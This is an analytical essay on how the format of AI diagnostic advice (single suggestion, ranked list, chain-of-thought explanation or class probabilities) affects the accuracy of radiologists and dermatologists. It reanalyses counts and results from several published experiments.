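| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

Radiologists with a list gave GPT-4's first diagnosis more than twice as often as radiologists with a single suggestion when GPT-4 was wrong, and slightly less often when it was right. The researchers report consistent results when they count a match with any of the five entries.

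This difference is striking, but it rests on very little wrong advice: five single suggestions, seven first entries and four chain-of-thought explanations. The cases were not the same in each group, and the list may have contained more of the tempting errors. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without AI. The researchers have put the answers online, so someone could find out how many by checking how often the group without AI gave the same wrong diagnoses.

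The list percentages also don't match the reported counts. With 30 radiologists and 13 correct first entries, no division of the 13 cases between right and wrong explanations produces both 87.7% and 75.0%. The percentages fit the top-5 totals of 16 correct lists and 4 wrong ones, though some other splits also fit. If the researchers sorted the lists that way, the high adherence to wrong advice describes only lists that omitted the correct diagnosis.

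The percentages for the other two groups fit exactly one set of counts each:

| Radiologists' answers | Single suggestion | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 320 (66.7%) | 340 (73.9%) |
| Overruled a correct diagnosis | 40 (8.3%) | 28 (6.1%) |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 34 (7.1%) | 28 (6.1%) |
| Overruled a wrong diagnosis | 86 (17.9%) | 64 (13.9%) |
| Total | 480 | 460 |

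Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with chain-of-thought explanations (28 of 92 times) as with single suggestions (34 of 120). This casts doubt on the researchers' argument that the explanations worked because seeing the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the AI's output.

The share of answers that followed a correct diagnosis was 7.2 points higher in the chain-of-thought group, which accounts for its entire lead in accuracy. About 4.4 points came from GPT-4 getting one more case right in that format, and the other 2.8 came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often. This assumes that the judges marked an answer correct whenever it matched a correct diagnosis from GPT-4. Compared with a short suggestion, the explanations seem to have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses but no better at rejecting wrong ones.

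Radiologists who overruled a wrong diagnosis often chose another wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the single-suggestion group must have scored below 75%. In that group, 66.7% of answers were correct and followed correct advice, so fewer than 40 of the 86 answers in which radiologists overruled a wrong suggestion can have been correct. This may be why the list group's high adherence to wrong diagnoses reduced its accuracy so little, since many of those radiologists would have been wrong anyway.

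Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

### Separating the format from the advice

If the single-suggestion group had instead received the first entry from each of GPT-4's lists, two more of its 20 suggestions would have been wrong. These radiologists were right 89% of the time after a correct suggestion and less than a third of the time after a wrong one. The change would therefore have lowered their accuracy by at least 0.10 × (0.89 − 0.33), or between five and six percentage points. They would have been about three points less accurate than the list group instead of 2.5 points more accurate.

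The chain-of-thought group's advice was right in three more cases than the list's first entries. By the same calculation, that difference accounts for at least nine points of the group's 9.7-point lead over the list. Both calculations are rough, because they assume that the radiologists would have treated the swapped cases like the others. A three-point lead is also well within the margin of error. Still, the calculations show that worse advice could explain most or all of the list's poor result, even if the format itself did no harm.

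Spitzer and colleagues tried to deal with this problem in two ways. First, they ran a regression on all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 2.8 times as high with a chain-of-thought explanation as with a list (P < 0.001), and about 1.7 times as high as with a single suggestion (P = 0.016).

That looks like strong evidence for a real effect of format, but the regression may not have adjusted for the most important difference. Unless it says otherwise, the article counts a list as correct if any of its five entries is right, and by that rule the lists and the chain-of-thought explanations were each correct in 16 cases. If the regression used that rule, it did not account for the lists putting the right answer first in only 13.

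They also looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. This is the fairer comparison, and here the list came out on top:

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| List | 95.83% |
| Chain-of-thought | 94.02% |
| Single suggestion | 89.58% |
| No AI | 77.60% |

These percentages correspond to eight cases (for example, 230 correct answers out of 240 in the list group). Scores this high would be very unlikely if GPT-4 had been wrong on even one of the eight, so the comparison almost certainly includes only good advice. The list did no harm in these cases and may have helped a little more than a single suggestion. A list seems most likely to mislead when the advice is wrong in all three formats, and how the formats compare then remains unknown.

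The researchers call the differences in GPT-4's accuracy a strength of the design, because prompts also change a model's accuracy in real use. That is reasonable if the question is which prompt a hospital should use, since a hospital that asks for a list also gets the list's mistakes. To test the format alone, an experimenter could generate one list per case and show some doctors the whole list and others only the first entry.

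### Why a list might make its first entry more convincing

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and so narrows a doctor's search, as the pruned diagrams did in the fault-tree experiments.

This can explain only part of the result. The correct diagnosis was missing from four of the 20 lists. In three others it was second, and a doctor who searched only within the list could still have found it. It was never at ranks 3 to 5, so the last three entries added 60 wrong diagnoses across the 20 cases. The experiment therefore could not test whether radiologists notice a correct diagnosis at rank 3 or below.

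According to the article's results section, every diagnosis in the lists had a short justification. This contradicts the article's claim that the lists, unlike the chain-of-thought explanations, came without explicit reasoning for each option. The lists were longer on average, but GPT-4 wrote about 40 words on each of the five diagnoses in a list, compared with about 190 on the one diagnosis in a chain-of-thought explanation.

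The content of those 40 words may matter more. In the eye cancer case, GPT-4 wrote that lymphoma was "less likely" because it would not usually spread so widely, that pseudotumor did not explain the liver masses, and that sarcoidosis was the "least likely" of all. A radiologist who read these reasons to reject the alternatives would have four extra arguments for metastatic carcinoma, the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list. If the other lists were similar, radiologists may have read them more as an argument for the first diagnosis than as a set of possibilities, which would fit the high adherence to wrong diagnoses. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not include a list without justifications or one with a reason to take each alternative seriously.

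The radiologists rated the three formats as similarly helpful, so their opinions would not have revealed any of this. Boj Friedrich Hoppe, one of the researchers, said in a statement from LMU University Hospital (2026) that what matters is whether physicians can follow the reasoning and judge the recommendation critically. The counts above support the importance of following the reasoning more than the importance of judging the recommendation critically.

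### Would a more accurate model change the result?

The advice came from a version of GPT-4 dating from February 2024, and several generations of models have appeared since. The article gives the dates of the experiment as 21 November to 1 December 2025, but a preprint from March 2025, *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2025), had already reported the same 2,020 answers and the same gains, so the radiologists probably did the cases in late 2024.

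Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may suit more accurate models better. This makes sense compared with using no AI, because habitually following the first entry does less harm when that entry is usually right. It is less convincing compared with a single suggestion, because a model with a better first answer leaves fewer correct diagnoses lower on the list. Greater accuracy strengthens the case for a list over a single suggestion only if the right answer tends to be near the top when the first answer is wrong.

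AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* quotes researchers who concluded that language-model lists of possible diagnoses help most in difficult cases and offer little in routine ones, where radiologists quickly reach a confident diagnosis.

Chain-of-thought explanations may also become more misleading in some cases as models improve, because a more fluent model can write a more persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis. A team led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital studied chest imaging and found that good rationales led readers to follow correct advice but might also make them rely too much on incorrect advice, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. The team thought that expertise might protect readers from persuasive but wrong rationales.

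A dermatology experiment with nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, had a similar result. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a persuasive explanation made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training. Even the radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment, who were specialists, followed wrong chain-of-thought advice 30% of the time.

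## Skin cancer images: probabilities for seven diseases compared with one malignancy score

The radiology experiment could not cleanly separate the format of GPT-4's advice from its accuracy. A 2020 skin cancer experiment in *Nature Medicine* has less of this problem because the three AI displays it compared all showed advice from the same image classifier.

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, found that clinicians named many more diseases correctly when they saw the classifier's probabilities for seven diseases. They did no better when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant. A malignancy score doesn't name a disease, so the experiment didn't compare a list of diagnoses with a single suggested diagnosis.

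### Four aids for the same photographs

The researchers trained their classifier on about 10,000 dermoscopic images, close-ups of the skin taken through a lighted magnifier. Each image showed one of seven kinds of lesion. Three counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group of actinic keratosis (a precancerous growth) and intraepithelial carcinoma (a very early cancer). The four benign kinds were moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (small firm lumps) and vascular lesions.

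The 302 raters came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. In each test, a rater saw 28 images, four of each disease, and chose one of the seven diagnoses for each image, first without help and then with one of four randomly assigned aids. The researchers collected 13,428 ratings between May 2019 and January 2020, about 11 per rater for each aid.

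| Aid | What the rater saw | Effect on accuracy | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The image alone | | 5.6 seconds |
| Seven AI probabilities | The classifier's probability for each disease | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| Malignancy score | One AI probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images | The four most similar images of each disease, which the AI picked from its training set | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
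| Seven crowd probabilities | How often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each disease | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

Raters gained 13.3 percentage points (95% interval 11.5 to 15.2) from the AI's seven probabilities. A second look at the image can't explain this gain, because raters also had a second look with the malignancy score and the similar images. They answered faster with most of the aids than without any, probably because they had already seen the image.

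The similar images were slow to use because raters had to work out the diagnosis themselves from up to 28 thumbnails, and over time raters opened fewer of the images. Tschandl and colleagues thought another version might still help. *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, a 2023 reader study, describes a version that retrieved images more accurately (84% compared with 77%), but those figures measure the search, not the clinicians' diagnoses.

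### Why the malignancy score could not compete

The raters had to name one of seven diseases, but the malignancy score only indicates whether a lesion is likely to be malignant. Even if the score were never wrong, a rater who knew nothing about skin would still have to guess among three malignant diseases or four benign ones. In a test of 28 images, 12 malignant and 16 benign, that rater would name the right disease in about eight. Guessing without the score would get about four right, and choosing the top disease from a perfect set of seven probabilities would get all 28.

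Raters know a lot about skin, but the malignancy score can help them only when they are deciding between a malignant disease and a benign one, such as a melanoma and a mole. A score of "84% malignant" doesn't help a rater choose between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, because both are malignant.

Raters did respond to malignancy probabilities. On average, they switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a probability below 25%, although nobody had told them what threshold to use. They seem to have treated a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, which is sensible, whereas a 50% threshold would weigh the two errors equally.

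Tschandl and colleagues suggest that a malignancy score suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy. They tested the classifier alone on such a decision, using photographs that 93 people at high risk of skin cancer took of their own skin. With a cutoff of 17%, which they took from the raters' behaviour, the classifier flagged 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer and correctly cleared 59.2% of the others. It named the exact disease in only 53.9% of the images. The sample had few cancers and no melanomas, so the 95.2% is uncertain.

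Clinicians also distinguish cancer from benign lesions better with AI help. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that their sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) rose from 74.8% without AI to 81.1% with it. Specificity (the share of benign lesions they identified as benign) rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, according to *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of such analyses. The pooled experiments used different tasks, so these averages don't isolate the effect of a malignancy score.

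The seven probabilities may also work for yes-or-no decisions. Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 doctors to reconsider suspicious lesions they had previously examined in person, without telling them the patients were their own. With the probabilities on screen, the doctors changed their plan from cutting out a lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and they made no more of these switches for malignant ones. Nobody tested the malignancy score on the same decision.

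### Whether the other six probabilities helped

The researchers didn't test a display with only the top disease, for example "melanoma, 84%", so we can't tell whether the raters gained from seeing all seven diseases or just the classifier's best guess.

The scores suggest that the classifier's top diagnosis alone could have been enough. The classifier averaged 77.7% accuracy across the seven diseases. Each test had equal numbers of each disease, so a rater who always copied the top entry would have scored about the same. Raters who saw all seven probabilities scored 77.0%, and when they changed a diagnosis, it was nearly always to the top entry.

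The other six probabilities may still have been useful. Some raters may have used them to judge when to distrust the top entry, and raters who saw only one disease might have followed it less often. But if the lower entries had helped raters correct many of the classifier's mistakes, we would expect the raters to have done better than the classifier alone, and they did not.

The article's abstract states that good AI support raises accuracy above that of either AI or physicians alone, which was true of groups. On 600 images, the researchers combined the votes of small groups of raters with the classifier's seven probabilities and chose the disease with the highest average. This method was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the groups without AI and 76.9% for the classifier alone. Because a computer combined the votes and probabilities, the lower probabilities may contain useful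 information that individual raters didn't get from the screen.

The seven diseases were also the only possible answers, and every image showed one of them. The correct diagnosis was always on the display, so q in the earlier formula was zero, and the experiment could not show the harm a list does when it omits the patient's disease.

### Who changed their diagnosis

The least experienced raters changed their first diagnosis 26.0% of the time after seeing the seven probabilities, compared with 14.7% for experts with more than ten years of experience. Gains also shrank with experience, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.18), so experience alone is a poor predictor of who will benefit.

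Confidence made a larger difference. The researchers inferred it from response time rather than asking raters how sure they were, and counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that rater's average. Raters changed their diagnosis 14.7% of the time when confident and 37.5% when not.

| Experts' first answer | Gain from the seven probabilities (95% interval) | Switched when the AI's top entry disagreed |
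|---|---|---|
| Confident | −0.7 points (−6.8 to 5.4) | 29.8% |
| Not confident | 13.4 points (6.3 to 20.6) | 53.9% |

Experts therefore gained only when they were unsure. Tschandl and colleagues call the experts' benefit marginal, though their gain of 13.4 points is as large as the average for all raters. They recommend that experts who feel confident ignore the AI or not use it.

The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from only 15 experts, and speed is an imperfect measure of confidence. An expert may answer quickly because the image is easy, in which case the expert and the classifier would both be right and the AI would add nothing. Experts most need the AI when they are quick and wrong on a hard image, and these averages reveal little about such cases. The rule would also be risky for beginners, who tended to accept AI advice that contradicted them even when they had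 answered quickly.

### Deliberately wrong probabilities

Tschandl and colleagues then tested what happens when the AI fails. They recruited 155 raters, showed them only the seven-probability display, and altered the probabilities for some of the images. If the classifier had ranked the right disease first, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random wrong disease came first.

The median rater gained 9.5% with the classifier's real output and lost 6.3% with the altered output. Every experience group was vulnerable to the altered output, including the experts. The display always lists all seven diseases, but this did not stop raters from abandoning the correct one.

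The raters lost less accuracy than they would have by always copying the top entry, which was wrong for every altered image. If they began near the 63.6% accuracy of the main experiment, a drop of 6.3 points means a net loss of about one correct answer in ten. The two medians roughly suggest that the typical rater would do better without the AI only if faults like these affected more than about 60% of images, though even at lower rates some doctors would abandon a correct diagnosis.

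The altered cases also differ from real classifier errors in two ways, which have opposite effects on how easy they are to reject. A random wrong disease may look nothing like the lesion in the image, which makes it easier to reject than a real error. But the researchers altered cases that the classifier had got right, and classifiers tend to be more certain about those. Real errors often come with a flatter spread of probabilities, which an attentive clinician could notice, while the altered display may have shown as much certainty as a correct one.

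This test had only one display, so it is unknown whether a wrong single suggestion would have done more harm. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with two possible answers, melanoma or mole. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (Maron and colleagues, 2020), 12 dermatologists classified 100 images each, alone and then with a classifier's answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%. But when the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time.

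That 39% and the one in ten above measure different things, so comparing them does not show that seven probabilities protect clinicians better than one answer. The 39% counts every correct answer that the dermatologists abandoned, while the 6.3% is a net loss, after subtracting any wrong answers that raters corrected. Maron and colleagues had also told the dermatologists how well the classifier performed, and real confusions between melanoma and mole are harder to spot than random errors. With only two possible diseases, a list is also nearly the same as a single answer, because naming one disease leaves just one alternative.

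### The same display with newer models

Two later experiments replaced the 2020 classifier with better models but kept the same display. Both used the same website and drew on the same set of 1,511 test images, and some of the same researchers took part, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, gave 89 dermatologists probabilities from two models. The researchers built the second model from the first by adding rewards and penalties set by dermatologists, with a heavier penalty for missing a melanoma. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, tested 41 clinicians with PanDerm, a model trained on more than two million skin images.

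| Experiment | Clinicians alone | With seven probabilities | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues, 2020 | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% |
| Barata and colleagues, first model | 68.0% | 75.3% | 77.8% |
| Barata and colleagues, second model | 68.0% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Yan and colleagues, PanDerm | 69% | 80% | 81% |

In every row, the clinicians with AI scored within three points of the AI alone. In the first three rows, the AI's scores come from the whole test set, so they don't cover exactly the same images as the raters' scores. With PanDerm, clinicians who had scored low on the website's introductory exercises gained 17 points, middle scorers gained 12 and high scorers gained 6.

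Yan and colleagues think the aided clinicians matched PanDerm's accuracy because they used its advice selectively. That may be so, but selective use raises accuracy above the AI's only if clinicians reject more wrong advice than right advice. Here, they seem to have rejected roughly equal amounts of each.

Barata and colleagues' two models also show how much a list of seven can resemble a single suggestion. They measured how widely each model spread its probabilities, using Shannon entropy:

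H = −[p_1 log₂(p_1) + … + p_7 log₂(p_7)]

Entropy is zero if one disease has all the probability and about 2.8 bits if all seven are equally likely. The first model's median was 0.30 bits, roughly that of a 95% and 5% split between two diseases, so for a typical image a dermatologist saw one tall bar and little else. The second model's median was 1.46 bits, close to that of a 50%, 30% and 20% split among three diseases. Dermatologists were right 4.6 percentage points more often with this flatter display.

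Barata and colleagues suggest that the second model helped more because it was less overconfident. If they are right, a list works better when it gives the alternatives enough probability for a clinician to take them seriously. But the second model also found more of the melanomas (79.5% compared with 61.4%), and two of the ten images in each test were melanomas. Better advice could account for most of the improvement, as it could in the radiology experiment.

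All of these scores may be higher than they would be in ordinary practice. In June 2026, Julien Anriot and colleagues published a test with 1,117 cases in nine categories of lesion, deliberately including rare and atypical tumours. PanDerm, using images alone, was right in 72.2% of cases, and an older type of classifier in 56.7% (McNulty, 2026, *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*). The 652 physicians averaged 65.9%, but those with more than ten years of experience reached 74.2% (Smith, 2026, *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses*).

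The physicians in that test had no AI help, so it can't show how they would have used PanDerm's output. But if aided clinicians tend to end up about as accurate as the AI, the most experienced ones could become less accurate by using it on cases like these. PanDerm was, however, better than the physicians at separating benign from malignant lesions, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82 compared with 0.65, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

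### Other ways to show the AI's answer

Recent skin-lesion studies have varied the display in other ways, but none from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared showing clinicians only the top disease with showing them the full set.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) comes closest to an experiment on answer format. The study gave 76 dermatologists 16 images of melanomas and moles and compared an AI that explained its answers with one that didn't. The explanations raised balanced accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. The choice was again between two diagnoses, so the AI could not give a longer list.

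Language models can produce lists from a much wider range of diseases. In *Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025), the model DermFlow put the correct diagnosis first for 47.1% of 68 suspicious lesions and included it somewhere in its list for 92.6%. No clinician used the lists, but the 45-point gap suggests that a list could help a lot.

The sample makes that gap less impressive. Of the 68 lesions, 49 were melanomas and 15 were atypical, meaning abnormal but not cancerous. If the scorers accepted "atypical mole" for the atypical lesions, a list that read "melanoma, atypical mole" for every patient would have contained the right answer about 94% of the time, but a clinician who already suspected melanoma would have learned nothing from it.

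Conformal sets could avoid this problem by growing longer only when the AI is unsure. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) applied them to skin lesions, aiming for sets that contain the correct disease 80% of the time. On one of its two image collections, most sets had only one or two diseases. The researchers did not test the sets with clinicians.

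## General skin disease: one suggestion added to the doctor's list, or up to five from the AI

Clinicians in the skin cancer experiments chose from seven diseases, and the AI gave each one a probability. But a family doctor diagnosing a rash has to think of the possible diseases herself, and an AI can either add to her list or supply its own.

Two large experiments compared diagnosis of skin disease with and without AI help. In one, the doctor wrote up to three diagnoses and the AI then offered one more. In the other, the AI showed the clinician up to five. Neither experiment randomly assigned some clinicians to get one suggestion and others to get up to five.

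### One suggestion and three buttons

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, simulated diagnosis from a photograph with little or no patient history, a common task in remote dermatology. Their participants included 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. The 364 photographs showed 46 diseases, mostly rashes and other conditions that look like inflammation. Eight diseases made up 78% of the photographs, and most of the results below cover only those eight, which include eczema, Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema.

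Each photograph went through the same steps:

1. The doctor typed up to three diagnoses, the most likely first. Predictive text helped with the names, but she did not know which diseases the experiment included.
2. If her list did not already match the AI's diagnosis, the website showed it to her.
3. She pressed one of three buttons, which put the AI's diagnosis first, added it to her list, or kept her list as it was.
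4. The website told her the reference diagnosis and showed a brief burst of fireworks if her list contained it.

The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of two AIs. The first was a real classifier, which was right for 47% of all the photographs and about 57% of those showing the eight main diseases. For the second, the researchers imitated a better future system by correcting a random 65% of the real classifier's mistakes, which raised its top-1 accuracy to 84%. They warned doctors in the instructions that the AI was "not perfectly accurate" but gave no figure.

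Without help, the dermatologists' three diagnoses included the right one for 38% of photographs, and the primary-care physicians' for 19%. Their first diagnoses were right for 27% and 14%, respectively. These scores are low partly because a single photograph omits a lot of information, and partly because the mix of diseases was very different from what doctors see in practice. The collection had 48 photographs of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, which fewer than one person in 10,000 has, and 31 of eczema, which about one person in 37 has. A doctor who guesses the common disease will therefore be wrong more often here than in her clinic. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained to recognise these eight diseases, so its suggestions probably helped more than they would with ordinary patients.

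The doctors were also volunteers. Most came through Sermo, an online network for physicians, which emailed 17,900 of them offering $5 or $10 to take part, and about 4% did. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who recognised an easy photograph of acne and finished at least ten images.

### Adding a diagnosis and changing one's mind

The table shows what happened with the real classifier on the eight main diseases.

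| | Dermatologists | Primary-care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before the suggestion | 27% | 13% |
| First diagnosis right, after it | 36% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, before (up to three entries) | 37% | 17% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list, after (up to four entries) | 60% | 47% |

A list can improve in the way the last two rows show without any thought from the doctor, even though those rows look much more impressive than the first two. If a primary-care physician always added the AI's suggestion without looking at the photograph again, her accuracy couldn't fall, because nothing would leave her list. The list would include the right diagnosis whenever the AI was right, so her top-4 accuracy would be at least 57%. The real physicians reached 47%.

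Groh and colleagues also scored the lists with the AI's suggestion replacing the doctor's third diagnosis, which kept them at three entries. The totals (59% and 46%) were almost the same as with the extra entry, so the longer list does not explain the rise. The doctors' third guesses were rarely right, so replacing one with a suggestion from a decent classifier loses almost no correct answers.

Top-1 accuracy is a better test of judgement, because it rises only when a doctor ranks the AI's diagnosis above her own first choice. It rose by nine points in both groups. Doctors could change their answers at that stage only by using an AI suggestion, so a second look at the photograph can't explain the gain.

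For every 100 photographs, the dermatologists' lists gained the right diagnosis 23 times, but it reached first place only about nine times. The primary-care physicians' lists gained it 30 times, and it also reached first place about nine times. This rough comparison suggests that doctors put most of the correct suggestions they accepted below first place, especially the primary-care physicians.

The AI was right for 57 photographs in 100, and the physicians' own lists were right for 17. The AI therefore offered a correct diagnosis that was missing from the physician's list for between 40 and 57 of every 100 photographs, depending on how often both were right about the same photograph. The physicians accepted 30 of these suggestions, between half and three-quarters, and turned down the rest. They put about one in five first.

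A physician who always put the suggestion first would have been right on more than half of the photographs instead of 22%. In the skin cancer experiments, by contrast, clinicians ended up within three points of the AI's accuracy.

With help from the partly fake AI, primary-care physicians put the right diagnosis first about 31% of the time, four points more than dermatologists without help. Their gain was large by the standards of this literature, but the AI was right for about 83% of the same photographs, so the physicians missed most of the possible improvement.

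Doctors could have been cautious because they didn't know how accurate the AI was and had already committed to an answer. The game also showed fireworks whenever the right diagnosis was anywhere in the doctor's differential and didn't penalize wrong extra entries, so a doctor who thought the suggestion plausible had little reason to do more than add it.

The doctors seemed to learn how far to trust the AI. Both versions made the same prediction for 236 photographs, so any difference in how doctors responded to these must have come from their experience with the other images. Dermatologists changed their lists in 40% of these cases with the real classifier and 47% with the better one, and primary-care physicians did so in 54% and 61%. Feedback after each photograph was apparently enough to raise acceptance by seven percentage points within about ten images, though doctors in a clinic rarely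 find out the right answer so quickly.

### When the suggestion was wrong

Wrong suggestions did little damage to the doctors' first diagnoses. When the AI was wrong, top-1 accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points among both dermatologists and primary-care physicians, and doctors replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. If each group started near its average accuracy, 27% for dermatologists and 13% for primary-care physicians, the dermatologists lost about one in 22 of their correct diagnoses and the primary-care physicians about one in 11. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because doctors probably did worse than average on the photographs the classifier got wrong.

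Even so, the dermatologists in the melanoma experiment by Maron and colleagues gave up far more of their correct answers (39%). They had only two diagnoses to choose from, so they could not accept the AI's without giving up their own. Groh and colleagues let doctors keep their own diagnosis and add the AI's as another possibility.

The wrong suggestions may also have been unusually easy to reject. When the classifier classified a photograph as showing none of its eight diseases, the website suggested one of 36 others at random. The less common diseases in the collection ranged from vitiligo to scabies, so a random choice would often have been obviously wrong for the photograph.

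Doctors whose own answers were all wrong were more easily persuaded. When the AI was wrong too, dermatologists put its suggestion first 10% of the time and primary-care physicians 14%. Replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy, but it might still lead to the wrong treatment.

Wrong suggestions also made the lists longer. Dermatologists' lists had an average of 1.40 wrong diagnoses before the suggestion and 1.58 after it, and primary-care physicians' lists went from 1.55 to 1.72. That is about one more wrong diagnosis for every six lists. These entries carried no penalty in the experiment, but in a clinic each could mean another blood test or biopsy, or more worry for the patient.

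The balance looks favourable for one dangerous disease, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. Dermatologists identified 18% of cases without help, 26% with the real classifier and 31% with the better one. Their specificity stayed at 99%, so the improvement did not come from mistaking many more rashes for lymphoma.

### What the order of the buttons did

The researchers also randomized the order of the three buttons. Half of the doctors saw "Update my top prediction" at the top and "Keep my differential" at the bottom, and the other half saw the reverse.

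Reversing the order had no significant effect on whether doctors used the suggestion, but it changed where they put it. With "Update my top prediction" at the bottom, doctors chose that button nine percentage points less often and added the diagnosis nine points more often. As a result, top-1 accuracy was 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary-care physicians than with the original order.

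Moving a button made a twelve-point difference, slightly more than the nine points that dermatologists gained on average from the real classifier. Many doctors evidently found the suggestion plausible but had no firm view on whether it should come first, so the screen layout affected where they put it. Top-1 accuracy is still a better measure of judgement than top-4 accuracy, but it also partly reflects the layout.

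Here the AI was right far more often than the doctors, so a layout that encouraged them to put its suggestion first raised their scores. The same layout would probably lower scores if the AI were less accurate than its users.

### Darker skin

Before they saw any suggestion, doctors of all kinds were about four percentage points less accurate on photographs of dark skin than on photographs of light skin. The real classifier did not have this gap on the eight main diseases, where it was right for 58% of the photographs of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin.

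Its suggestions nevertheless widened the gap among primary-care physicians by five points, both for the first diagnosis and for the whole list. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues propose that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin, so a suggestion leaves them with a possibility they cannot assess.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Physicians who reported seeing mostly or only white patients were already seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. If the explanation is right, an AI that is equally accurate for everyone can still help some patients less, because the benefit depends on whether the doctor can check its advice, and a list of five diagnoses gives her more to check than a single one.

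### Up to five diagnoses from the AI

In *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (2021), Jain, Way and colleagues had primary-care physicians and nurse practitioners diagnose 1,048 teledermatology cases with and without an AI tool that showed up to five possible diagnoses and its confidence in each.

The measure was agreement with the diagnoses of dermatologists. Escalé-Besa, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis in Primary Care*, a systematic review, give the results:

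| | Without AI | With AI | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-care physicians | 48% | 58% | 10 points (8 to 11) |
| Nurse practitioners | 46% | 58% | 12 points (10 to 14) |

The intervals are narrow, so the tool clearly helped. With it, the nurse practitioners caught up with the physicians.

*A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier behind the tool. Liu and colleagues developed it with 16,114 cases, each including photographs and clinical information, from a teledermatology practice that served 17 sites. The classifier distinguished 26 common conditions, which cover about 80% of the skin cases in primary care, and made a secondary prediction across 419 conditions. In a test on 963 cases, its first diagnosis matched that of a panel of three dermatologists 66% of the time. Six other dermatologists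 matched the panel 63% of the time, six primary-care physicians 44% and six nurse practitioners 40%.

If the classifier was about as accurate on the 1,048 cases that Jain and colleagues used, the clinicians with AI came fairly close to the level of dermatologists, at 58% compared with 63%. Nobody should expect a score near 100%, because trained dermatologists disagree with the panel this often. On the same assumption, the clinicians would have scored higher by copying the AI's first entry every time. With its help, physicians made up about 10 of the 18 points that had separated them from the AI.

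Counting the rest of the list, the clinicians left even more correct suggestions unused. In a preliminary analysis, the classifier's first three suggestions included the right diagnosis in 90% of cases. If it was equally accurate here, the clinicians made omission errors in at least 32 out of 100 cases.

The choice between a list and a single suggestion depends heavily on how many of those omissions were second or third on the list, and the average gains do not show this. The first entry alone might have produced the whole gain, as with the seven probabilities for skin cancer. But the lower entries had more room to help than they do with many classifiers, because about 23% of the right diagnoses were at rank 2 or 3. With the worked example's invented figures for the clinician's behaviour, a three-entry list from this classifier would beat its single suggestion if she adopted more than about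 56% of the right diagnoses at those ranks.

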